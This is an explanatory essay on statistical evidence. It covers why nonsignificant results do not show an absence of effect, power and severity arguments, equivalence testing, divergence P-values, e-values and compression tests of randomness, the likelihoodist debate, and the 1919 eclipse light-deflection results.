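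In *Reply to Greenland*, Seliger, Meier and colleagues (2017) objected that they had interpreted only their own study as showing no association, and had consistently described the earlier ones as pointing to an inverse relation. That is a fair correction, but their own interval would not support "no association" even if nobody had studied the question before. In a later review, *Drug Repurposing of Metabolic Agents in Malignant Glioma*, they describe the same result as a "non-significantly decreased risk", which is better. They add that risk did not fall steadily as the number of prescriptions rose, with a P-value for trend of 0.979. This is relevant because a real protective effect would probably produce a steady fall. But it is another large P-value, and without an interval for the trend, a reader can't tell how steep a decline the data leave open.

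None of this shows that statins prevent glioma. Greenland says only that there is an inverse association across the three studies, which may reflect prevention, bias or both. Later prospective data suggested a somewhat higher risk among statin users. The association in the three studies may well be an artefact, but that would not mean the studies found no association.

### How often researchers make this inference

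Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined how often psychology articles draw such conclusions. They read the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021, each of which discussed at least one nonsignificant result (a P-value above the cutoff). They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed an effect. They had expected the error to become rarer over the years but found no clear sign that it had.

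Earlier audits found rates of 38%, 63% and 72%. Part of the increase comes from stricter counting. Two of the earlier audits had accepted softer statements, such as "the groups were similar", as correct, but Murphy and colleagues counted them as errors. When an article contained several statements about nonsignificant results, they also chose the one that best revealed what its authors thought, and this was very often the mistaken one. Their figure therefore estimates how many articles contain the error at least once, and would be too high as a rate per statement.

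Another objection is that authors who write "no effect" may mean "an effect too small to matter". Murphy and colleagues themselves think that effects of exactly zero hardly ever occur in nature. But when they considered this defence, they found that none of the 599 articles stated the smallest effect that would have been of interest, and only a handful used "no effect" language for small effects that were significant. This makes it hard to believe that the authors had judged the effects to be negligible.

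The audit with the 72% figure, *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, covered 137 nonsignificant findings mentioned in the abstracts of three journals in 2015. It also recalculated results as Bayes factors, and fewer than 5% of them gave strong evidence for no effect.

### The argument from high power

Researchers who want to defend "no effect" often appeal to power, the probability that a test will reject the tested value if some stated alternative is correct. Suppose a trial had 90% power to detect a certain benefit, and the test did not reject 0. They would argue that if the benefit were real, the trial would almost certainly have found it, so the result must favour 0.

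This reasoning is good for someone who knows only that the test did not reject 0. That outcome has a probability of 95% if 0 is correct and 10% if the alternative is correct, so it favours 0 by 9.5 to 1. But a reader of the trial report also knows the estimate, which can favour the alternative.

A test with a cutoff of 0.05 rejects 0 when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors away. For 90% of estimates to land beyond that point, they must be scattered around a value another 1.28 standard errors further out. The alternative is therefore 3.24 standard errors from 0. Now suppose the estimate is 1.8 standard errors from 0. The P-value for 0 is 0.07, so the test does not reject it. But the estimate is only 1.44 standard errors from the alternative, and the likelihood ratio is

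exp((1.8² − 1.44²)/2) ≈ 1.8

in favour of the alternative. The same thing happens with any estimate between 1.62 standard errors, which is the midpoint, and 1.96. If the alternative is correct, nearly half of the nonsignificant results from such a trial will fall in this zone.

Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null Over the Alternative*, imagines a flawless trial in which 48 of 1,000 patients on a new treatment have an adverse event, compared with 32 of 1,000 on placebo. The risk ratio is 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 2.33. The P-value for a ratio of 1 is 0.07, and the trial had over 85% power to detect a doubling of the risk. A company could truthfully report that a powerful trial had found no significant increase. Yet the P-value for a doubling is higher, at 0.20, and the data favour a doubling over no increase by 2.3 to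 1.

Greenland had seen the argument as an expert for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over whether the epilepsy drug gabapentin increases the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The defence's statistician calculated that the pooled trials had 80% power to detect a risk ratio of 3.18. The statistician assumed a risk of 0.22% among patients on placebo, taken from trials of all epilepsy drugs, but the placebo risk in the gabapentin trials was 0.05%. The ratio of 3.18 was just the ratio that gave 80% power, and nobody in the case had claimed an effect that large. The power to detect a doubling of the risk was under 25% with the defence's placebo risk and under 10% with the risk from the gabapentin trials. The gabapentin trials contained three cases, and the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 41.

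Some researchers try to avoid this arbitrariness by calculating the power to detect an effect equal to the estimate, called observed power. This is just the P-value on another scale. Among nonsignificant results, those with higher observed power have smaller P-values, so they provide more evidence against 0, though people commonly take high observed power as evidence for 0. Greenland calls the practice double counting, because a reader who sees both figures thinks they are two pieces of information.

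Seliger and colleagues could not even have used the argument from power. If the true odds ratio had equalled the combined estimate from the two earlier studies, their study would have had only about a 25% chance of rejecting an odds ratio of 1.

### Comparing no effect with the planned effect

A likelihood ratio can compare no effect with a particular alternative directly, without a power calculation. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, calculated this ratio for 169 nonsignificant results from trials published in six leading medical journals in 2021. Their alternative was the benefit that each trial's planners had assumed when setting the sample size. The data favoured no effect in 154 cases, with a ratio above 10 in 117 of them, and favoured the assumed benefit in the other 15.

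The most extreme of those 15 was a trial of surgery before birth for babies with a hole in the diaphragm. Survival was 1.27 times as high with surgery (interval 0.99 to 1.63). The planners had assumed a ratio of 1.36. Although nonsignificant, the result favoured the planned benefit over no effect by about 5 to 1.

P-values were a poor guide to these likelihood ratios. The rank correlation between them was only 0.16, where 1 would mean that both put the trials in the same order. The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the effect that the planners had hoped for. Two trials had similar observed hazard ratios and intervals, but one had been planned for a hazard ratio of 0.79 and the other for a more ambitious 0.70. The data were about neutral in the first trial and favoured no effect by 9.6 to 1 in the second.

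Perneger and Gayet-Ageron conclude more than their calculation allows when they say that many nonsignificant results are conclusive evidence that a treatment has no effect. In a trial with 90% power and an estimate of exactly 0, the data favour 0 over the effect the trial was designed to detect by 191 to 1, over an effect half as large by 3.7 to 1, and over one a quarter as large by 1.4 to 1. Such a trial is good evidence that the treatment works less well than the trial's planners hoped, but it barely distinguishes no effect from a small one.

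This also helps explain why strong evidence for no effect was so common in the medical trials and so rare in the psychology audit. A Bayes factor averages over many possible effects, including small ones that predict almost the same data as 0. Each medical trial was compared with one effect, usually a large one, and more than three-quarters of the trials' intervals excluded that effect.

### Mayo's reply: which effects would the test have detected?

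The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses Greenland's paper in a post of the same name on her blog, Error Statistics. She accepts his arithmetic and asks why it should matter. In her example, a test of whether a mean is above 12 rejects 12 when the sample mean, which has a standard error of 0.2, is above 12.4. The test has 84% power against a true mean of 12.6. A sample mean of 12.35 is not high enough to reject 12, even though it is closer to 12.6 than to 12.

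According to Mayo, power analysis was never meant to show that the true mean is 12. She quotes Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who popularised power analysis, as calling the inference from nonsignificance to no difference "always strictly invalid". Cohen thought a researcher could instead conclude that the effect is no larger than some negligible size, if the test had high power to detect an effect of that size. In Mayo's example, the researcher would therefore conclude that the mean is below 12.6.

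This answers Greenland's objection as far as it concerns Cohen. The claim that the mean is below 12.6 includes 12.35, which fits the data better than either 12 or 12.6. Greenland's likelihood ratio compares only 12 and 12.6. So the data can favour 12.6 over 12 and still give some reason to think that the mean is below 12.6. Greenland criticises a different argument, which people do make, as his court case shows.

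Mayo also thinks power is too coarse, because it treats every nonsignificant result alike. Power is the probability of a sample mean above the cutoff. She replaces it with severity, which uses the observed sample mean instead of the cutoff. In her example, the observed mean is 12.35. If the true mean were 12.6, there would be an 89% chance of a higher sample mean than that, so the result is evidence that the true mean is below 12.6. An observed mean of 12.0 would be much better evidence, with a severity of 99.9%, though the power is 84% in both cases. For the claim that the true mean is below 12.2, an observed mean of 12.35 has a severity of only 23%.

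Applied to the statin study, severity separates the conclusions that the data justify from those they don't.

| Claim about the odds ratio | Chance of an estimate below 0.75 if the ratio were at the stated limit |
|---|---|
| It is above 0.5 | 96% |
| It is above 0.56 | 90% |
| It is above 0.8 | 39% |
| It is at least 1 | 10% |

Seliger and colleagues could have said that if heavy statin use halved the odds of glioma, their study would almost certainly have produced a lower estimate than it did. But they had no such grounds for ruling out a reduction of 20% or less.

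In a case like this, severity is one minus a one-sided P-value, where the P-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme in one direction. A claim that the ratio is above 0.5 has high severity because the data fit 0.5 badly and lower values even worse. Mayo thus reaches a positive conclusion by refuting every value of the ratio that would make it false.

### Refuting everything outside a negligible range

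Equivalence testing applies the same idea on both sides of "no effect". Researchers first state a range of values they would regard as negligible, then test its lower limit against higher values and its upper limit against lower ones. If both one-sided P-values are below 0.05, they conclude that the effect is inside the range. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range.

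Suppose that an odds ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as negligible. Drug regulators use these limits for a different purpose, to judge whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in about the same amount as the original. In the statin study, the one-sided P-value is 0.012 for an odds ratio of 1.25 or more and 0.61 for an odds ratio of 0.8 or less. The study therefore provides good evidence against an increase of 25% or more, but none against a reduction of 20% or more, since its estimate of 0.75 is itself below 0.8.

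Even an estimate of exactly 1 would not have passed the equivalence test, because with the same standard error the one-sided P-value would have been 0.16 at each equivalence limit. To pass with that estimate, the study would have needed about 2.8 times as much data, or roughly 7,000 people with glioma. The actual 90% interval runs from 0.52 to 1.09, so the study could show equivalence only to someone who regarded almost a halving of the odds as negligible.

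The choice of range is the weak point of the method. A 20% reduction in a rare tumour would prevent few cases among statin users, whereas the same reduction in heart attacks would save many lives. Statistics can't settle which reduction is negligible, and someone who chooses the range after seeing the data can make almost any study pass. But the choice is visible, so a reader who disagrees can redo the test with another range. That isn't possible when an author writes "no association" without saying how large an association would have counted.

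A study can even reject a ratio of 1 while showing that the association is negligible. For example, a very large study might find an odds ratio of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.04 on the log scale. The usual test would reject a ratio of 1, with 5.9 bits of information against it, but the interval, from 1.02 to 1.19, would lie entirely inside the negligible range. "No association" would then be literally false, but true if it meant that the association was negligible, which is what Cohen thought researchers intended.

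### When a wider range gets a smaller P-value

Refuting every value outside a range requires a P-value for a hypothesis that covers many values. Such P-values can lead to contradictory conclusions, as Mark Schervish objected in 1996 and the antidepressant data illustrated. He considered an observation of 2.18 with a standard error of 1. A standard test of whether the true value is between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a P-value of 0.0502, and the same test for the range from −0.82 to 0.52 gives 0.0498. At a cutoff of 0.05, a researcher would reject the wider range but keep the narrower one, even though the wider range contains it.

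| Range | P-value at the near end | P-value at the far end | Their average (Schervish's P-value) | Largest P-value in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.0930 | 0.0074 | 0.0502 | 0.0930 |
| −0.82 to 0.52 | 0.0969 | 0.0027 | 0.0498 | 0.0969 |

This test's P-value is the average of the P-values at the two ends of the range. Widening the range moves the near end slightly closer to the observation, which raises its P-value by 0.0039, but moves the far end much further away, which lowers its P-value by 0.0047, so the average falls. The far end has little to do with how well the range fits, because the range already contains values that fit much better.

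Greenland's solution is to take the largest P-value in the range, which he calls a divergence P-value. It depends only on the distance between the data and the nearest value in the range. That distance is 1.68 standard errors for the first range and 1.66 for the second, so the P-value rises from 0.0930 to 0.0969. Adding values to a range can never lower its divergence P-value, because it can't move the nearest value further from the data.

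Schervish's P-value has an advantage for making decisions. If the true value is exactly 0.5, a test based on it rejects the range from −0.5 to 0.5 in 5% of studies, as intended. A test based on the largest P-value rejects it in only 2.7%, so it will also fail to reject more false hypotheses. Greenland accepts this drawback and distinguishes decision P-values, designed to give tests good error rates, from divergence P-values, designed to describe fit. The question of what an interval shows about the evidence is about fit, so his choice seems right.

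### Scoring a range by what lies outside it

David Bickel and Alexandre Patriota reached the same rule by requiring that conclusions about different hypotheses should never contradict each other. It led them to possibility theory, a branch of mathematics that gives every hypothesis two numbers instead of one probability. The statistician Ryan Martin has built a general account of statistical inference on the same theory. The possibility of a range is the largest P-value inside it. Its necessity is

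necessity of a range = 1 − largest P-value outside it.

Possibility measures how far the data are from refuting a range of values. Necessity measures how strongly the data refute all the values outside the range, so it can count in favour of the range, which a P-value for the range cannot do. In the statin data, the ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 have a possibility of 0.78 and a necessity of 0.

| Hypothesis about the odds ratio | Largest P-value outside it | Necessity |
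|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.074 | 0.93 |
| 0.48 to 1.17 (the 95% interval) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A 95% interval always has a necessity of 0.95, because every value outside it has a P-value of 0.05 or less. So if the interval fits inside a range that somebody has declared negligible, the data count in favour of that range. The best-fitting value, which must then be inside the range, has a likelihood at least 6.83 times that of any value outside. In the likelihood sense, this supports only the best-fitting value over each value outside the range, one at a time. Support for the range as a whole would require weights for all the values in it.

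The elimination works because every possible value lies either inside or outside the range, whereas someone choosing among a few rival theories may have overlooked the right one. Like any refutation, it also depends on the background assumptions.

A single point on a continuous scale can never have a necessity above 0, however good the data are. If the estimate were exactly 1, the ratio 1.001 would have a P-value very close to 1, and 1.0001 would have one even closer. The largest P-value outside the point is therefore always 1 in the limit, so the point's necessity is 0.

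A likelihood ratio can measure support for one value over another. If the estimate were exactly 1, with the statin study's standard error, the data would favour a ratio of 1 over a ratio of 0.5 by about 105 to 1, but over 0.99 by only 1.001 to 1. Whether the data could support "no association", in the literal sense of a ratio of exactly 1, therefore depends on whether the alternatives include values as close to 1 as 0.99.

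## Five heads in a row and compressible random numbers: whether evidence needs an alternative

Whether data support a value depends on the alternatives. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether evidence against a value also depends on the alternatives. Aust and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads five times in five tosses.

If the tossing is fair, the probability of five heads in five tosses is 1/32. No result contains more heads, so 1/32 is also the P-value, which gives exactly 5 bits of information against fairness. This calculation uses no alternative hypothesis, but a likelihood ratio requires one, and Aust and colleagues consider two. If the coin has heads on both sides, five heads are certain, so the data favour this hypothesis over fairness by 32 to 1. The second alternative is that the person tossing the coin always starts with heads facing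 up. A coin lands slightly more often on the side that started on top, and Aust and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research to put the probability of heads at about 51.5% in this case. The data favour this same-side bias over fairness by only about 1.2 to 1, because the two hypotheses predict nearly the same results.

The same 5 bits correspond to strong evidence against fairness in one comparison and almost none in the other. Even the ratio of 32 does not make a two-headed coin probable. Someone who thought beforehand that one coin in a million has two heads should now put the chance that this one does at about 1 in 31,000.

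### A tail on the fifth toss

If the fifth toss had come up tails, the likelihood of a two-headed coin would be 0, because such a coin can't land tails, and the data would favour fairness over it by an infinite factor. The P-value for fairness would be the probability of four or more heads, so it would rise from 0.031 to 0.19. It would rise only because four heads are less extreme than five, whether or not anyone had thought of a two-headed coin.

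| Result | P-value for fairness | Bits against fairness | Two-headed coin over fairness | Same-side bias over fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 0.031 | 5 | 32 | 1.2 |
| Four heads, then a tail | 0.19 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.1 |

To see the elimination in P-values, a tester would have to test the two-headed coin separately, which gives a P-value of 0.

In the first row, 1 divided by the P-value equals the likelihood ratio for the two-headed coin. Aust and colleagues call this an unlikely coincidence. It arises because five heads are the most extreme result possible and a two-headed coin is certain to produce them. When errors are normal, a P-value of 0.031 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most 10, so 5 bits do not generally correspond to odds of 32 to 1. An approximation by Jeffreys converts P-values into Bayes factors, but it also requires the sample size and a prior.

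The 5 bits don't depend on a particular rival hypothesis, but they do depend on which results the tester counts as extreme. In *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, Greenland and Rafi point out that counting bits as runs of heads assumes that any loading favours heads. Someone equally worried about loading towards tails would count five tails as just as extreme, which doubles the P-value to 0.0625 and leaves 4 bits.

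### Files that should not shrink

Cryptography and computer simulation need long strings of 0s and 1s that behave like fair coin tosses. A thousand fair tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, all equally improbable, so a string's improbability is no reason to suspect the generator that produced it. Ryabko and Monarev, in *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing*, propose compressing the string with an ordinary file-compression program and rejecting randomness if the file shrinks.

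The test works because there are far fewer short files than long ones. A compression program must give different files different codes so that the originals can be recovered, so it can shorten only a small share of all possible strings. With the usual kind of code, at most one string in 2ᵏ can shrink by *k* bits or more. A properly working generator will therefore produce a string that shrinks by 20 bits or more at most about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

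Ryabko and Monarev tried this on RANDU, a generator known to be poor, and on a published collection of good random numbers. They took 100 files of five million bits from each source and rejected randomness if a file shrank by even one byte when compressed, which happens to at most 1 in 128 truly random files. Two compression programs, RAR and ARJ, each shortened all 100 RANDU files and none of the good ones. A simpler test, which checks only whether 0s and 1s are equally common, flagged 2 of the 100 RANDU files.

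Chugg and colleagues use the compression test to ask what such evidence supports. Every compression program implies a probability distribution, in which a string stored in *L* bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ. Under the usual kind of code, these probabilities add up to no more than 1. If the program stores a 1,000-bit string in 980 bits, it implies a probability of 2⁻⁹⁸⁰ for that string, while fair tossing gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The ratio is 2²⁰, so the data favour the program's distribution over fair tossing by about a million to one.

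Yet nobody believes the string came from the distribution that RAR implies. RANDU multiplies its last number by a constant and keeps the remainder after a division, which has nothing to do with how RAR stores files. A different compression program would also imply a different distribution. The million-to-one ratio is good evidence that the string is not random, but it is hardly evidence that the string came from RAR's distribution.

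### Evidence as winnings

The million in this example is what Chugg and colleagues call an e-value. An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative number calculated from the data by a rule fixed in advance, and it averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is correct.

One can think of it as the payout on a ticket that costs 1 dollar. If the tested hypothesis is correct, people who buy such tickets make no profit on average, so a large payout is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. The probability of a payout of 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise those payouts alone would push the average above 1 dollar. This limit also holds for a bettor who reinvests the winnings over many rounds and stops whenever he likes. An ordinary P-value loses its guarantee when researchers use the results so far to decide whether to continue.

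In the coin example, imagine bettors who each start with 1 dollar and bet a fixed share of their money on heads at every toss, at even odds.

| Share staked on heads | Chance of heads this implies | Dollars after five heads | Dollars after four heads and a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 32 | 0 |
| Half | 75% | 7.59 | 2.53 |
| 3% | 51.5% | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| None | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Each final sum is both an e-value for fairness and a likelihood ratio. A bettor who stakes half their money on heads multiplies it by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails. These are the probabilities of heads and tails for a coin with a 75% chance of heads, each divided by the probability for a fair coin. The first bettor is in effect betting on the two-headed coin, and the third on the same-side bias.

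Large winnings are evidence against fairness, but small winnings are not necessarily evidence for it, since a bettor may win little either because the hypothesis is correct or because the bet was poor. After the tail, the first bettor has nothing, which is conclusive support for fairness over a two-headed coin. The second bettor has made 2.53 dollars from the same tosses, which is weak evidence against fairness. The last bettor ends with 1 dollar however unfair the coin is.

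Chugg and colleagues give two conditions for reading a small e-value as evidence in favour of the tested hypothesis. First, its reciprocal must be an e-value for the rival, so that the bet is also fair when the roles are reversed. Second, the rival must be a serious hypothesis about the world. The two-headed coin satisfies both conditions. The compression program's distribution fails the second, so the program's failure to shorten a string does not show that the string is random. In Ryabko and Monarev's results, for example, RAR and ARJ did not shorten any of the 50,000-bit or 100,000-bit files from RANDU, a bad generator, but another of their tests flagged all 100 of the 100,000-bit files.

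An e-value does not require the bettor to specify a rival hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that measurements between 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5, whatever the shape of their distribution. For each measurement *x*, a bettor can take a bet that multiplies their money by 1 + (*x* − 0.5). If the average is 0.5, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. Ten measurements of 0.9 would turn 1 dollar into almost 29. Calculating an ordinary likelihood ratio here would require choosing one of the infinitely many distributions with an average of 0.5, and a second distribution to compare it with.

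Every e-value has an implicit rival hypothesis, though. If the probability that the tested hypothesis gives each possible result is multiplied by the payout for that result, the products add up to at most 1, because the payout averages at most 1 under that hypothesis. The products can therefore serve as the rival's probabilities, scaled up if they add up to less than 1. The e-value is never larger than the likelihood ratio of this rival over the tested hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues conclude that e-values can provide evidence against a single hypothesis, and that the implicit rivals may be only useful tools.

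The S-value can be a bet. Greenland and Rafi note that if it is calculated with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones, it averages at most 1 under the tested hypothesis and is therefore an e-value. After five heads it pays 3.47 dollars, much less than the 32 dollars received by the bettor who guessed that the coin had two heads. But if the first four tosses are heads and the fifth is a tail, it still pays 1.67 dollars, while that bettor loses everything.

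### The case for requiring a rival

Advocates of likelihood can accept the compression test, since it is a likelihood ratio, but they deny that it is evidence about randomness considered without an alternative. Richard Royall wrote that observations have "no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis", in a passage that Deborah Mayo quotes in her 2014 blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*.

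The philosopher Elliott Sober defends this view in detail. If a theory implies that something will happen and it doesn't, the theory is false. Sober shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that this rule doesn't extend to probabilities. A theory can make a result very improbable, and the result can occur, without the theory being probably false. For example, a good theory of a roulette wheel gives double zero a probability of 1/38. If 3,800 spins produce 100 double zeros, that is exactly the number the theory leads us to expect, yet the theory gives that particular sequence a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

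This example is not a problem for anyone who uses P-values sensibly, because 100 is the expected number of double zeros, and a test based on that number would give a P-value of 1. Sober has a better example, which he takes from Royall. A man sends his valet to fetch an urn and wants to test the hypothesis that 2% of the balls in it are white. He draws one ball, and it is white. Under the hypothesis, the probability of this was 0.02, or 5.6 bits against it. But the man owns only two urns, and in the other one just 0.0001% of the balls are white. The draw gives 19.9 bits against that urn, so it favours the 2% hypothesis by 20,000 to 1.

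Sober concludes that assessing a hypothesis against data requires a second hypothesis to compare it with. He allows an exception for a hypothesis that rules out the observed result altogether, as the two-headed coin rules out tails. His main target is the argument that complex organs are too improbable under evolution, so they must be the work of an intelligent designer. He replies that even if evolution made such organs very improbable, this would favour design only if design made them more probable than evolution did, and the advocates of design do not say how probable it makes them.

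Mayo objects to this position in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) because somebody can always construct a rival that fits the data perfectly, like the hypothesis that God ordained the exact sequence of coin tosses. If any rival will do, there is evidence against almost every hypothesis. Sober avoids this by asking which other hypotheses we should consider, but we can't answer that from the likelihoods alone.

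E-values restrict the rivals in another way, by requiring the bet to be placed before the result is known. If the coin is fair, someone who bets 1 dollar on one sequence of six tosses has a 1-in-64 chance of collecting 64 dollars, so the payoff averages 1 dollar. Naming the sequence after the tosses would yield 64 dollars every time, and that payoff is not an e-value because its average under fair tossing exceeds 1 dollar.

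### Misfit before anyone has a rival

Fisher thought that a very improbable result leaves a "simple disjunction": either something exceptionally rare has happened or the theory is not true. Sober accepts the disjunction but denies that it is evidence against the theory. Cox and Hinkley's textbook nonetheless has a chapter on pure significance tests, in which the statistician spells out only the hypothesis being tested.

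Rafi and Greenland extend the S-value to tests that check a model without specifying an alternative. The best known is Karl Pearson's chi-squared test, which takes the difference between each observed count and the count the model predicts, squares it, divides it by the predicted count, and adds up the results. Textbooks call this a test of "goodness of fit", but a larger total means a worse fit. A researcher can use such a test to learn that a model predicts badly without having another model to replace it.

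Researchers often act on evidence against a hypothesis before they have a specific alternative. An engineer who finds that every RANDU file can be compressed should stop using RANDU for cryptography, even before learning what is wrong with it. Sober could reply that the engineer does have an alternative in mind, because generators often fail and their failures tend to leave patterns that a compression program can exploit. Ryabko and Monarev state an alternative, but it includes every source with stable long-run statistics other than fair tossing, so it has no likelihood until someone assigns weights to all those sources.

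The urn and generator examples differ in whether all the possibilities are known. The man knows that he owns two urns, so once he has compared them, the 5.6 bits add nothing. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a generator can fail, so a misfit there is a reason to think that the explanation is one nobody has listed. Most scientific problems are more like the generator, which favours Fisher, Cox and Greenland. But their argument works only if some unlisted possibility is credible and would predict the data better, and in that sense Sober is right that a hypothesis is never tested without an alternative.

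Part of the disagreement is over the word "evidence", which Amrhein and Greenland call a "loaded and disputed term". Even if people agreed on terminology, they could still disagree about whether someone who has only a likelihood ratio is missing something.

### The less bad of two refuted values

Mayo writes that one hypothesis might be less likely than another given the data, "but so what?" In her view, this is not evidence for or against either hypothesis.

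Suppose that an estimate is 5, with a standard error of 1, and that a researcher is comparing the values 0 and 1. The value 0 is five standard errors from the estimate, and 1 is four. The likelihood ratio is

exp((5² − 4²)/2) = exp(4.5) ≈ 90

in favour of 1. Yet if 1 were correct, only about one study in 16,000 would produce an estimate this far away. There are 20.7 bits against 0 and 13.9 bits against 1. The data support 1 over 0 and refute both.

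An advocate of likelihood can answer that comparing 1 with 5 shows how badly 1 fits, because the data favour 5 by almost 3,000 to 1. Nobody should settle for 1 if 5 is a possible value. But if theory allows only 0 and 1, and the errors really are normal, the researcher is like the man with two urns. Something very rare has happened whichever value is true, and 90 to 1 is the right measure of the evidence for 1 over 0.

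But researchers are seldom that sure about the errors. A second study has an estimate of 1 and a standard error of ⅓. The value 0 is three standard errors from the estimate and the value 1 equals it, so the likelihood ratio is again exp(4.5), or about 90. Suppose that both studies had a 1% chance of a gross error, typically ten times as large as an ordinary one.

| | Estimate 5, standard error 1 | Estimate 1, standard error ⅓ |
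|---|---|---|
| Bits against 0 | 20.7 | 8.5 |
| Bits against 1 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio of 1 over 0, normal errors | 90 | 90 |
| Likelihood ratio of 1 over 0, with a 1% chance of a gross error | 1.4 | 83 |

In the first study, the support for 1 almost disappears. A gross error is a more probable explanation for the estimate of 5 than an ordinary error of four or five standard errors, and it could have produced that estimate about as easily if the true value were 0 as if it were 1. In the second study, the value 1 can explain the estimate without a gross error, so the ratio hardly changes. This difference was visible in the bits against 1 but not in the original ratio, which was 90 in both studies.

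The figure of 1.4 is itself a likelihood ratio, and an analyst who had allowed for gross errors from the start would have found it without calculating an S-value. An analyst who had not thought of gross errors has good reason to consider them after seeing a misfit of four standard errors. The misfit does not show that a gross error caused it, because the bits measure evidence against the value and the assumptions together. The instrument might instead read 4 units too high, in which case the data favour 1 over 0 by only 1.6 to 1. If it reads 5 units too high, they favour 0 over 1 by the same factor.

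## The 1919 eclipse: when refuting one value counts in favour of another

When theory allows only a few values, refuting all but one of them can be strong evidence for the one that remains. British astronomers argued this way in 1919 after measuring how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. If gravity bends light, a star close to the Sun in the sky should appear slightly further from it than usual. Such stars are visible only during a total eclipse, so two expeditions photographed them during the eclipse of 29 May. The astronomers then compared the stars' positions with their positions in photographs taken at night.

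The parameter is the apparent shift of a star at the edge of the Sun, in arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, wanted to distinguish three values. The shift would be 0 if gravity did not affect light, and 0.87 if light fell towards the Sun as ordinary matter does under Newton's law. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, the Sun also curves the space around it, which doubles the shift to 1.75. Einstein stressed that his theory had no adjustable quantity, so he could not have altered it to fit a different result.

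Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer and early champion of relativity, observed the eclipse from Principe, an island off West Africa. Clouds left him only two usable photographs, which gave a shift of 1.61 ± 0.30. Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin, of the Greenwich observatory, took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. One had a 4-inch lens and produced seven good photographs, which gave 1.98 ± 0.12. The other, an astrographic telescope, gave 0.93. But it had gone out of focus during the eclipse, and Frank Dyson, the director of the Greenwich observatory, set its result aside.

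### From probable errors to P-values

Dyson and colleagues give the figures after the ± signs as probable errors, which astronomers then used, rather than standard errors. Half of all errors are smaller than the probable error, which in a normal distribution equals 0.6745 standard errors. Dividing by 0.6745 therefore gives standard errors of about 0.18 for the 4-inch lens and 0.45 for Principe, the figures Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) use in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*. Mistaking the Principe probable error of 0.30 for a standard error would give a P-value of 0.014 for the Newtonian value, instead of 0.10.

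| Telescope and tested value | *z* | P-value | S-value (bits) | The data favour 1.75 over this value by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principe, 0 | 3.58 | 0.0003 | 11.5 | 570 to 1 |
| Principe, 0.87 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Principe, 1.75 | −0.31 | 0.76 | 0.4 | – |
| Sobral 4-inch, 0 | 11.0 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 91 | 8 × 10²⁵ to 1 |
| Sobral 4-inch, 0.87 | 6.17 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 30.4 | 80 million to 1 |
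| Sobral 4-inch, 1.75 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 2.3 | – |

Eddington's photographs alone do not refute Newton's value of 0.87, because their 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 2.49. Einstein's value is also inside the interval and is much closer to the estimate, so the data favour it by 3.7 to 1. That support is slight, since someone who began with even odds between the two would still give Newton's value a probability of 21%. Eddington therefore went too far when he wrote that the Principe results made Newton's value "at least very improbable".

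The 4-inch lens gave a much clearer result. Its interval, from 1.63 to 2.33, contains Einstein's value but neither of the others. It gives 30.4 bits against 0.87, well above the 22 that particle physicists require for a discovery, and its likelihood ratio very strongly favours 1.75. If the errors of the two telescopes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 300 million to 1 in favour of 1.75 over 0.87.

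### What elimination requires

The 30.4 bits against 0.87 would have been the same if Einstein had never proposed 1.75. They count in favour of 1.75 only if two further premises are true. First, one of the three values, 0, 0.87 or 1.75, must be correct. Second, the background assumptions must hold, because otherwise a fault in the telescope or the analysis might explain the misfit. If both premises are true, ruling out 0 and 0.87 leaves only 1.75.

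The first premise is automatically true when a researcher refutes everything outside a range, but not here, because a list of three numbers leaves out nearly all the values that the shift could have had.

A poor fit between the remaining value and the data can give some warning that a premise is false. *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* (Kennefick, 2009) retells Eddington's story about Edwin Cottingham, the clockmaker who went with him to Principe. Before they left, Dyson explained the three possible results to Cottingham, who gathered that a bigger shift would be more exciting. Cottingham asked what would happen if they found twice Einstein's value, which matched none of the three. Dyson replied that Eddington would go mad and Cottingham would have to come home alone.

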